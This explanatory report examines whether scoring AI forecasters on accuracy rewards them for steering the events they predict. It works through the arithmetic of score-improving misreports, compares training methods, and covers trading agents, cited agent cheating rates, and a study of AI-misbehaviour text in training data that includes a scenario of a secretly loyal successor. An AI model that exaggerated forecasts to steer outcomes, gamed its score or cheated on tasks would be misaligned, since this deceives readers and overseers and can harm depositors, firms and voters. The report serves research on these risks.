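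A company also has legitimate ways to improve its position. Arena lets developers test several versions of a model before release and then publish the one that voters like best. Critics argued that this inflates scores, because the best of many versions is partly lucky. Arena replied that the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappeared as new votes came in. The gap between Carbon and Argon on 24 November was also 11 points, so a temporary advantage of that size could decide a bet if the ranking was checked before the advantage faded.

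Publicity and bets can also create different incentives. A company wants its own models to rise in the rankings and perhaps its closest rival's to fall. A trader can profit from the rise or fall of any company in the contract, even an unrelated one, and needs the change to last only until noon on a particular day.

### Who might still act for the money?

A bet is most likely to sway people who can affect the result but gain little from the company's success. Junior staff may have few shares but still be able to delay a release by a day or two, for instance by asking for another round of tests. Their managers would have trouble telling whether the tests were needed. Junior staff usually can't bring a release forward on their own, so the danger is mainly in contracts that pay if a company misses a date.

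Contractors without shares may have even less to lose, especially if their contract ends soon, but they may still know the schedule and have access to the product. Companies seem to have noticed this, since Apple's November 2026 restriction on prediction markets also covers contractors (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*, 2026).

Outside voters have no job at the company to lose, and there are far more of them. They also have the least power, because one person's honest use of the site will hardly move a score. To win a bet by voting, they need two companies with close scores when the ranking is checked, a contract with enough money in it, and a way to get hundreds or thousands of false votes past Arena's defences. Traders can check the first two conditions in the public table and the order book, but only Arena is well placed to know how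 often false votes get through on that scale.

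## Does scoring an AI's forecasts reward it for steering events?

If people act on an AI system's forecasts, the system can steer events without placing a bet, casting a vote or controlling a release date. If developers score such a system on accuracy, the forecast that scores best is usually somewhat wrong but makes the event easier to predict. Whether the system learns to exploit this depends on how developers train it, and some common training methods give it no reason to.

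Proper scoring rules are guaranteed to reward honest forecasts only when the forecaster can't influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and most work on scoring rules also makes it.

### An exaggeration that improves the score

Take the shaky firm whose lenders read an AI system's forecasts. The system publishes a probability *p* that the firm will fail within a year, and some lenders withdraw credit when *p* is high. Suppose the true chance of failure after publication is

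*f*(*p*) = *c* + *bp*.

Here *b* measures the system's influence. If the forecast rises by 10 points and *b* is 0.4, the true chance rises by 4 points. The other number, *c*, is the chance of failure if the system publishes 0%. With *c* at 0.36 and *b* at 0.4, a forecast of 60% produces a true chance of 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6, or 60%. This is the only self-consistent forecast, meaning the only one that is still correct after the lenders have reacted.

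An honest system would publish 60% and expect a Brier loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it publishes 80% instead, more lenders withdraw and the true chance of failure rises to 68%. The expected loss is then

0.68 × 0.32 + (0.80 − 0.68)² = 0.218 + 0.014 = 0.232.

The misreport adds 0.014 to the loss, but the lenders' reaction makes it easier to predict whether the firm will fail, which subtracts 0.022. The system therefore gets a better score by misreporting, and the firm becomes more likely to fail.

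The table shows the best-scoring report for different levels of influence. In each row, *c* has the value that makes a 60% forecast self-consistent, so the expected penalty for an honest report is always 0.240.

| Influence (*b*) | Best-scoring report | True chance after publication | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 61% | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
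| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 0.080 |

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula that covers the first two rows. When *b* is below 0.5, the best report is (1 − *b*)/(1 − 2*b*) times as far from 50% as the self-consistent forecast, capped at 0% or 100%. If *b* is 0.4, the multiplier is 3, so when the self-consistent forecast is 60%, the best report is 80%.

Small exaggerations improve the score because the squared penalty for a small error is tiny. If the system with *b* at 0.4 reports 61%, the true chance becomes 60.4%. The error of 0.6 points adds 0.00004 to the loss, while the event becoming more predictable reduces the loss by about 0.0008, more than 20 times as much. The one exception at this level of influence is when the self-consistent forecast is exactly 50%, where a small push in either direction gains nothing.

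Forecasters sometimes score best by understating an event's probability, because a confident forecast can make the event less certain. Chan's example is an election in which supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win don't bother to vote. In Chan's formula for this case, a candidate who would have an 80% chance without any forecast has a 69% chance after a published forecast of 80%. The self-consistent forecast is about 73%, but the best Brier score comes from reporting 68%, which keeps more supporters worried enough to vote and leaves the true chance at 76%.

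### Predictable outcomes are not necessarily good ones

This arithmetic applies whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. If the same numbers described the firm's survival, the system would get its best score by overstating the chance of survival, and the lenders would help keep the firm in business.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes self-negating prophecies, which are forecasts of danger that people usually hope to make false by acting on them. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody forecasts it, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. The self-consistent forecast is 40%, and the forecast with the best expected score is 42.5%. A forecast of 100% would frighten people into cutting the true chance to 10%, but its expected Brier loss would be 0.90. An accuracy score therefore discourages the false alarm that would do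 the most to prevent the disaster. That may be the right policy, since people stop listening to false alarms, but the score would penalize them equally if people kept listening.

Something similar may have happened with Ebola. In the summer of 2014, a widely reported projection was for up to 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. The figure turned out far too high, and people later credited it with helping to prompt the international response, according to an account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. The projection assumed no further action, so it was not simply a bad forecast, but scoring it against the final count would penalize it for any cases it helped prevent.

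### From oracles to performative prediction

The worry about AI forecasters began with "oracles", proposed AI systems that can only answer questions. This restriction should make them safer than systems that act for themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, explain that it may not be enough, because an oracle still affects the world through its answers. They assume the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that wants its operators to release it, and ask how to make its answers safe.

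Their concern is broader than scoring, but they also identify which questions are risky for an oracle rewarded for being right. The safest are those whose answer doesn't depend on whether anyone hears it. The riskiest are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because then it is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it", they write.

They also ran a small experiment in which a neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6, but a forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right.

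With a squared-error score, 10.5 would also have been the best forecast, because its error is zero. Here the score rewards a self-fulfilling forecast but not misreporting. Profits in the experiment followed exactly from the forecast, whereas the shaky firm's fate stays uncertain even when the system knows the firm's true chance of failing. The system gains by misreporting only if doing so can reduce some remaining uncertainty about the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network did not learn to forecast 10.5, because they trained it only on cases in which nobody saw its answer.

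Abram Demski's short story about the "Predict-O-Matic" illustrates the preference for predictability. Its forecasting system seems to aim only at accuracy but ends up interfering with the world. One character recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever and reflects that this would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". A scored forecaster gains by preventing surprises, but the story also includes the opposite danger, familiar from bets on long shots, of a trader who profits by causing one.

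*Real-Life Examples* looks for cases of both. The clearest example of people making the world more predictable is governments that imposed fixed surnames so they could tax and conscript their subjects. The post ends by asking readers for more examples of this kind. Its other cases show forecasts affecting events, but none shows an AI system that learned to steer events because of its score.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the general problem into mathematics. They distinguish two things a developer might want from a predictive model:

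- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest possible loss on the outcomes that it brings about, holding those outcomes fixed. In the example of the shaky firm, this is the forecast of 60%.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss of any model, counting the fact that a different model would have brought about different outcomes. With *b* at 0.4, this is the forecast of 80%.

They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and their algebra gives the same answers as the formula for the firm. A machine-learning developer who wants low loss might reasonably prefer the optimal model, but someone who wants to know the firm's chance of failure should prefer the stable one.

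### How often is honesty the best policy?

The example of the firm assumed that lenders react in a simple way, and it used only one scoring rule, the Brier loss. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how far the problem extends in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They treat a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the forecast's own effect.

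They proved that the problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that makes honesty the single best strategy when forecasts don't affect events. For each such rule, events could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a dishonest forecast score better than the only one that would match the true probability once made. This can happen even when a change in the forecast always changes the true probability by a smaller amount.

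They also proved that such cases are normal. If the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth possibilities, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, setting aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. An honest report can be best only by coincidence, for example if the forecast has no influence at exactly that point. But the theorem doesn't show whether the errors are large enough to matter, since it counts even a report of 60.1% as dishonest when the true chance is 60%.

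A separate result limits their size. In words, the error in the best-scoring report is at most

influence × temptation ÷ penalty.

*Influence* is how far the true probabilities move when the forecast moves by a given amount. *Temptation* is how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score improves as the event becomes more predictable. *Penalty* is how sharply the expected score falls when the forecaster misreports. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier loss, the limit simplifies to *b* times the distance between the report and 50%. With *b* at 0.4 and a report of 80%, the limit is 0.4 × 30, or 12 points, which is the gap between 80% and 68%.

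The error can therefore never exceed half of *b*. It is at most 5 percentage points for an influence of 0.1 and 10 for an influence of 0.2. The largest errors occur when the event is already fairly predictable. If *b* is 0.2 and the self-consistent forecast is 87.5%, the best report is 100%, although the true chance is then only 90%.

The limit also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which is closely related to the loss developers use to train language models, the limit is about 0.22 × *b*, or 4.5 points when *b* is 0.2. That score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

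A report's distance from the self-consistent forecast can be greater than its error, because the true probability moves part of the way towards the report. The limit on that distance is the limit on the error divided by 1 − *b*. In the running example, 12 points divided by 0.6 is 20 points, the distance from 60% to 80%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways for the probabilities to depend on the forecast and found the report with the best Brier score in 948 of them. The average error of these reports was 0.10, which is about the error from overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. The error was 0.138 or more in a quarter of the cases and below 0.042 in another quarter.

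Errors above 5 to 10% were therefore common, but the simulated worlds reacted strongly to forecasts. The forecasts' influence, measured in the direction where it was greatest, averaged about 0.56. That figure isn't based on how real readers respond to forecasts, so the simulation shows what would happen if forecasts had strong influence, not how much influence they have.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on the forecaster's influence. But any rule that does so must punish the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, such as which of three companies will have the top-ranked model, no proper scoring rule can keep the error below a certain level for every way events might react to the forecast within that limit. That level shrinks only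 in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

This is roughly because extra outcomes give the forecaster more ways to misreport. With two outcomes, a misreport and its effect can only raise or lower the same probability, so a scoring rule can balance the penalty for misreporting against the gain at each value of that probability. With three, the forecaster might exaggerate one company's chances relative to a second's because doing so happens to help the third.

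### A bank that could go either way

Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have a choice to make, because more than one forecast can be self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their own. The chance of a run after a forecast of *p* is

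*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The last part is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts comes out correct. At 10%, readers stay calm and the bank is probably safe, but at 90%, most readers panic.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
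| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A system that publishes only self-consistent forecasts gets the same expected score from 10% as from 90%, though the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's depositors and staff. Of the self-consistent forecasts, only 60% has a lower expected score, because it leaves the outcome more uncertain.

If the system is willing to misreport, it does best by announcing that a run is certain. The true chance is then 94.6%, and the expected loss is 0.054. The score favours the run only because of the particular curve in this example. If the middle self-consistent forecast were 40% instead of 60%, the best report would be 0%.

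The same problem arises with election polls. An older paper quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* proves that a pollster can always find at least one forecast that will come true when published and will not change who wins. But other forecasts may also come true and cause the candidate who would have won without a published forecast to lose. A pollster who published one of those could cite the result as proof that the forecast was good.

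Checking the forecaster's record can rule out large misreports, but it cannot show whether a different honest forecast would have led to a better outcome. If a system reported 80% for many firms like the one with *b* at 0.4, about 68% of them would fail, and an auditor could spot the difference. If it reported 90% for many banks like the one in the example, about 90% would suffer runs, and the auditor would see no discrepancy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that forecasts that are calibrated in a sufficiently demanding sense, on the outcomes they bring about, are also performatively stable.

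An honest system has no such choice when only one forecast is self-consistent. In the comments on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on this research, a reply to a commenter concedes that worries about self-fulfilling prophecies apply less in that case. There is always exactly one self-consistent forecast if the true probability moves less than the forecast does, as it did with the shaky firm. The bank has three because its depositors overreact to forecasts around 60%, where an extra point on the forecast adds more than a point to the true probability.

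### What the forecaster has to know

The mathematics rests on three assumptions, each of which can be false: readers react to the forecasts, the forecaster knows how they react, and its forecasts have been selected for their effect on the score, including any effect caused by readers' reactions.

Most forecasts probably have very little influence on what they predict, and a forecast of rain has none. If *b* is 0.05, the best report for the shaky firm is 60.6% instead of 60%, and the true chance rises by about 0.03 percentage points. Few lenders would notice or care if the system misreported by that much. The danger comes from forecasts that people trust and can act on in time to affect the outcome, such as those about bank runs, credit and elections.

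A forecaster that overrates its influence can also lose by trying to steer. Suppose the system believes that *b* is 0.4 and reports 80%, but the lenders ignore it and the chance of failure stays at 60%. Its expected loss is 0.28, which is 0.04 higher than with an honest report. It had hoped to lower its loss by 0.008.

A system that is unsure whether its forecast influences the event still gets the best expected score by misreporting, but by a smaller amount. For each possible report, the expected Brier loss depends only on the average true probability the system expects after making it. A system that thinks *b* is equally likely to be 0.4 or zero therefore does best by treating *b* as 0.2 and reporting 63%. Reporting 60% is best only if the system expects to have no influence on average.

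*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a system could make self-fulfilling forecasts even if it was built not to know which forecasts are its own. The system might notice that some AI forecaster is nearly always right, without realising that it is that forecaster. The natural way to predict an event would then be to work out what that forecaster will say and say the same. Such a system could publish 90% for the bank and be right, even though it didn't choose 90% to improve its score.

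### Which training methods reward steering?

Training a system only on past events gives it no practice at steering. Its forecasts can't change whether a firm failed last year, so it scores best by forecasting what the evidence supports. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson argue that such a system may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without ever learning to choose them for their effects. If it later publishes forecasts that affect events, and it understands those effects, only self-consistent forecasts would match its beliefs.

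Training on live events doesn't have to reward steering either. In the usual method, the developer's software adjusts the system towards the forecast that would have scored better given what happened. It treats the outcome as fixed, even if the forecast helped to cause it. If the system starts by forecasting an 80% chance of failure for many firms with *b* at 0.4, about 68% of them fail, so on balance the adjustments lower the forecast. They cancel out only at 60%, where the forecast matches the share of firms that fail.

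Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly and fully retrain a model on the outcomes that its previous version produced. The shaky firm's forecast would go from 80% to 68%, then to 63%, 61% and on towards 60%. They proved that the forecasts settle like this if the loss function is suitably curved and outcomes are not too sensitive to the model. If either condition fails, the forecasts may never settle.

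Retraining removes the reward for steering but leaves the bank in danger. If the system first forecasts a 55% chance of a run, the true chance turns out to be about 54%, and repeated retraining eventually brings the forecast down to 10%. If it starts at 65%, the forecast ends up at 90%. The starting forecast therefore determines how likely a run becomes, even though the system isn't rewarded for either result. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider the retrained system safer than one that picks among the possibilities to improve its score, because the retrained system forecasts honestly and doesn't use the choice to pursue a goal of its own.

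Trial-and-error methods such as reinforcement learning are different. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions and learns to repeat the ones that earned the most reward. If the action is publishing a forecast and the reward is its score, the system can learn, without having to understand why, that 80% earns more on average than 60%, because the average includes the effects of the lenders' responses. Treutlein and Hudson name two standard techniques with this property: policy gradients, which make rewarded actions more likely, and Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each possible action.

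The system may need a lot of experience to learn this, though. A single Brier loss depends mostly on luck, and the advantage of 80% over 60% is only 0.008. In a simple comparison of averages, the difference would be twice its standard error only after about 5,500 forecasts at each level. With *b* at 0.5, where the best report is 100% and the advantage is 0.04, about 420 would be enough. A system that generalized across different kinds of event could need fewer for any one kind. A system with only weak influence on a few rare events would probably learn nothing from them.

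Developers can also reward steering without intending to. Suppose they try 50 versions of a training method, each of which treats outcomes as fixed, and keep the version whose forecasts score best over several months. This selection can still reward forecasts for changing outcomes. If one version produces an AI that tends to make confident public forecasts that come true because people believe them, that version has an advantage over the other 49.

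Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran simple tests for a related effect, in which a learning system improves its performance by changing the data it later receives. Systems trained with Q-learning sometimes did this, as did systems trained with meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the system itself learns. In a simulated service that recommended content to users, strong meta-learners performed better partly by changing which users they served or what those users liked. These were toy environments and the systems were not making probability forecasts, but the experiments show that adding an outer layer of selection can lead a system to act on an incentive that it did not act on under ordinary training.

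Betting markets can lead to self-consistent forecasts for much the same reason that ordinary training can. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which the price influences the event, and find that the price settles close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has a small share of the market. A small trader takes the price as given and bets on whether it is too high or too low. A trader large enough to set the price could profit from the price's effect on the event, as a scored forecaster can profit from a forecast's effect.

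Knowing how a system was trained does not settle what it will do. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that, in new situations, a model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded. *Partial Agency*, another post by Demski, describes how this could happen: a system with aims beyond the immediate score might still give answers throughout training that serve only that score. Even if it were trained entirely on past events, such a system could steer events once its forecasts became public, although its training had never rewarded steering.

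## Do today's AI forecasters have the opportunity to steer?

Most of today's AI forecasters have little opportunity to steer. Developers usually train them on events that are already over, and in the best-documented case of training on live events, nobody outside the project reads the forecasts. Systems that publish their forecasts or trade on them have more opportunity, but researchers have mostly tested such systems rather than trained them on the results.

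### How to train a forecaster on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model of 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket that had already settled. For each question, they picked a random date while the contract was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a probability. Its reward was the negative of its Brier loss. If it gave no valid probability, it received −1, the worst possible reward. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles and similar material.

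The model went through the questions only once, in date order. With repeated passes, it overfit severely, learning how past events had turned out instead of how to forecast.

Reinforcement learning also needs something to compare each reward with. In a common method called GRPO, the model forecasts the same question several times, and the software reinforces the answers that scored better than the group's average. Suppose an event has a 68% chance and the model gives two forecasts, 60% and 80%. The 80% forecast has the lower Brier loss by 0.12 if the event happens, and the 60% forecast has the lower loss by 0.28 if it doesn't. On average, the 60% forecast's loss is lower by 0.008, because 60% is closer to 68%.

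Standard GRPO then divides the differences within each group by their standard deviation, which can undo this. With two forecasts in the group, the division makes every win count the same, whatever its size, and the 80% forecast wins 68% of the time. The model therefore learns to exaggerate. Turtel and colleagues observed this with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges.

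An auditor who finds an AI system exaggerating can't conclude that it is steering, because a fault in the training method can cause exaggeration even in a system with no influence on anything.

Single outcomes are also a noisy reward. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that training on them with the Brier loss worsens calibration in practice, although in theory it should help. The paper tested this on win probabilities during American football games, rewarding the model at each play against the realised outcome. A reward too noisy to teach calibration reliably would probably also teach steering poorly, because the advantage from steering can be tiny for each forecast.

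The method is nevertheless spreading. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe, needs only 1,024 settled questions. It cut Brier loss on later questions from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3 and from 0.200 to 0.171 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used questions generated from daily news to raise an 8-billion-parameter model to the level of an OpenAI model 15 times its size.

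### How accurate are they?

Accuracy matters here because a forecast can steer events only if someone acts on it, and people are more likely to act on forecasts from a forecaster with a good record.

Some of the best results come from giving a general-purpose model a better procedure. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 calculate a starting probability from a statistical model where one was suitable, then adjust the odds for each relevant piece of news the calculation had left out. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter model that periodically condenses its research into a short summary and continues from there.

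| System | Questions | System's Brier loss | Loss of the market or human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues' trained model | Polymarket, 2025 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Cao and colleagues' procedure with GPT-5.4 | Polymarket, April–May 2026 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Cao and colleagues' procedure with GPT-5.4 | Kalshi, April–May 2026 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| DeepForecaster | Polymarket, August–September 2026 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

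The rows can't be compared directly, because some sets of questions are easier than others. DeepForecaster's result also comes from only 126 questions. But an AI forecaster has now beaten market prices on live questions, using a model that was no longer among the strongest by December 2026.

Some systems get part of their accuracy from market prices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an AI agent that was given the market price as a starting point. The agent beat a simple combination of market prices and historical base rates overall, but on the market questions alone its advantage was small enough to be due to chance. If such an agent published its forecasts, they would often add little to what readers could learn from the price, which would limit the agent's influence.

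### Where the reward can reach steering

Whether training can reward steering depends on what happens between the forecast and the score.

| Type of system | Can its forecasts or actions change the event? | Can the reward reach steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on settled questions | No | No |
| Trained live on private forecasts | Only through side effects of its research | In principle, but with almost nothing to gain |
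| Publishes forecasts to readers | Yes, if readers act on them | Only if the results affect training or selection |
| Trades or takes other actions | Yes, if it has the means | Yes, if training or selection rewards the results |

A system trained on settled questions can cheat only by finding out the answer, which may be in its training text or in a web page updated after the event. In their August survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat such leaks as a central problem for evaluation. Leaks are hard to stop. Murphy used four safeguards and still found later information in about 1.5% of the search results the agent kept. Leaks make a forecaster look more accurate than it is, but they don't give it practice at changing events.

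### Live training on private forecasts

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about events that had not yet happened. Each evening at 8 p.m., their software selects about 500 yes-or-no questions that should settle the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and it makes four separate attempts at each question. The next evening, the software looks up the results, scores each forecast by its negative Brier loss, and uses the scores to adjust the model. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their answers in time.

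Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days. All three became more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions.

Because the event comes after the forecast, the reward would include any effect the forecast had on the event. But the software only stores the forecasts, and the model's only other action is to search. Neither affects the weather in Dallas. Even when the question is which words Google will use on its next earnings call, an example from the project's separate benchmark, the model has no influence because nobody at Google sees the forecast. A question about the most popular search terms might be an exception, but a few thousand searches a day would barely affect the result.

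The training also lasted only eight days, enough for roughly 2,600 settled questions. That is far fewer than the 5,500 forecasts at each level that a simple comparison would need in the case of the shaky firm, whose lenders reacted strongly.

### Forecasts that readers see

AI forecasters could affect events if their forecasts were published. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, notes that this can happen without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. But training can reward this influence only if the scores of published forecasts feed back into the system, and the method of comparing them also matters.

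Suppose a model makes two forecasts for the shaky firm, 60% and 80%, and the developer publishes the second. The firm's chance of failure rises to 68%. If the software scores both forecasts against the outcome, the 60% forecast has the lower expected loss, 0.224 against 0.232, because it is closer to 68%. It would also have scored better than the 80% forecast if the developer had published 60%. Both forecasts benefit from the more predictable outcome, so comparing them cancels out that benefit. GRPO compares forecasts this way, so it gives little or no reward for steering, although dividing by the standard deviation can still teach the model to exaggerate.

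The result changes if the developer publishes one forecast per question and the software compares its score with an estimate of what the model usually earns. Each forecast then keeps the benefit to its score from its own effect on the firm, so publishing 80% has a lower expected loss (0.232) than publishing 60% (0.240). ReMax, the method behind Turtel and colleagues' most accurate model, uses a learned estimate like this, but they used it only on past events, where it could not reward steering. A developer who used it on published forecasts that influence events could reward steering without noticing.

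Some developers reward models for matching market prices instead of outcomes. Xu and colleagues explain that prices give more frequent feedback but also contain traders' errors. If people traded on such a model's published forecasts, the model could improve its score by moving the price without changing the event. Small trades might be enough to do this in small markets. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, purchases of $2 or less still affected prices two months later.

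Chai and colleagues trained DeepForecaster without using outcomes. A second language model, which never sees what happened, grades each stage of its research, for example on whether the sources are reliable and whether the evidence justifies a change in the probability. They chose this method partly because outcomes arrive slowly and are a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. In 150 research transcripts from other AI agents, forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as the rest.

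Such a reward doesn't depend on the outcome, so it can't encourage steering by rewarding forecasts that come true, even if the developer publishes every forecast. It could instead encourage research that looks sound to the grader but isn't.

None of these training projects, as their papers describe them, published forecasts and then trained on what happened after people had read them. Developers could still create a weaker incentive to steer by keeping whichever public forecaster has the best record.

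### Agents that trade or act

An AI trading agent, like a human bettor, can gain from making a particular outcome happen. So far, most experiments with such agents have given them no way to cause the outcome. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experimental market with ten agents running on GPT-5.2. Each agent received private evidence, the number of successes in 200 random draws, then gave a probability and placed, changed or cancelled orders. The agents could also put money into other investments, but none of these actions could cause the event.

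Turtel and colleagues' trading test and PolyBench, one of the benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' survey, both simulated trades against old records, so the trades couldn't affect real prices, let alone events. Turtel and colleagues assumed the model had bought one contract on each of 1,265 questions at the recorded price plus a cent for costs. It would have made $52 on contracts costing $433, almost entirely from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. Many of the AI systems tested on PolyBench lost money.

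Prediction Arena, another benchmark in the survey, lets AI systems trade in live markets with real money and scores them by profit or loss. The benchmark doesn't itself train the models to earn more, but a developer could use the results to choose which model to keep or could train on profits directly.

An agent that can only trade can influence prices. It has much more control over outcomes if it can also post on social media, send emails or use websites where people vote. An agent with a web browser and contracts on an AI ranking would have the same opportunity to steer as a human with the same contracts, and might find it easier to do hundreds of small tasks.

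An agent may not need to be trained on profit to steer. If someone told a capable agent to make as much money as possible from a contract, it might work out through ordinary planning that it could cause the event, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. The danger depends on the agent's instructions and permissions as well as its training. Xu and colleagues warn that broad permissions can also turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert.

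### Has a model changed an outcome to improve its score?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a language model changing an outcome to improve its forecast score. Xu and colleagues also conclude that existing evaluations have not established that AI forecasts influence the events they predict. This is only weak reassurance, because most of the tests gave the models no opportunity to influence outcomes.

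The closest experiments are older and much simpler. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built a test in which a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers. Each number averages zero, so zero is the most accurate guess for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but lets the program predict the first number exactly in the next. This lowers the expected total error over the two rounds whenever the first number's variance is above 0.25.

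Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to reduce the current error, almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the bad guess, even though accuracy was measured the same way.

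In a second test, a learner could give up half a point of reward in one round to gain a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues had set it to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should not have made this trade. With Q-learning, three of five learners made it 80–90% of the time. The learners tended to repeat their previous action, so one trade usually followed another, and Q-learning credited the later trade with the reward produced by the earlier one.

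Moving learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem in both tests, because a different learner then received the benefit. The same remedy did not work well in the simulated recommendation service. Population-based training changed the users there more than ordinary training did, but only once the system's accuracy exceeded 60%, so a weak system may pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

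These experiments show how an accuracy measure can reward interference that nobody intended. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because Krueger and colleagues made the influence strong and the benefit arrive only one round later, whereas a forecaster of bank failures might have to wait a year to benefit.

The security startup Gray Swan has more recent evidence on whether language models take improper shortcuts when they can. It tested AI agents in 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

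The high figures make it harder to assume that a model would pass up a profitable opportunity to steer. But they are indirect evidence, because cheating on a task differs from changing a real event to make a forecast come true. To steer deliberately, a model would have to know how readers will react, and often wait weeks for the result. Low figures don't rule out steering either, because a model could learn to publish exaggerated forecasts if such forecasts had earned better scores, without breaking any rule it was given.

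### When predictions of AI misbehaviour become training text

Predictions about AI can also come true because developers train language models on them. The training text includes research papers, news and fiction about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes models more likely to behave that way.

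They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices, and the systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

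Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One scenario drew on *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in story form, in which an AI system plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between building a successor that followed the developers' goals and one that secretly followed the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

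| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With added documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

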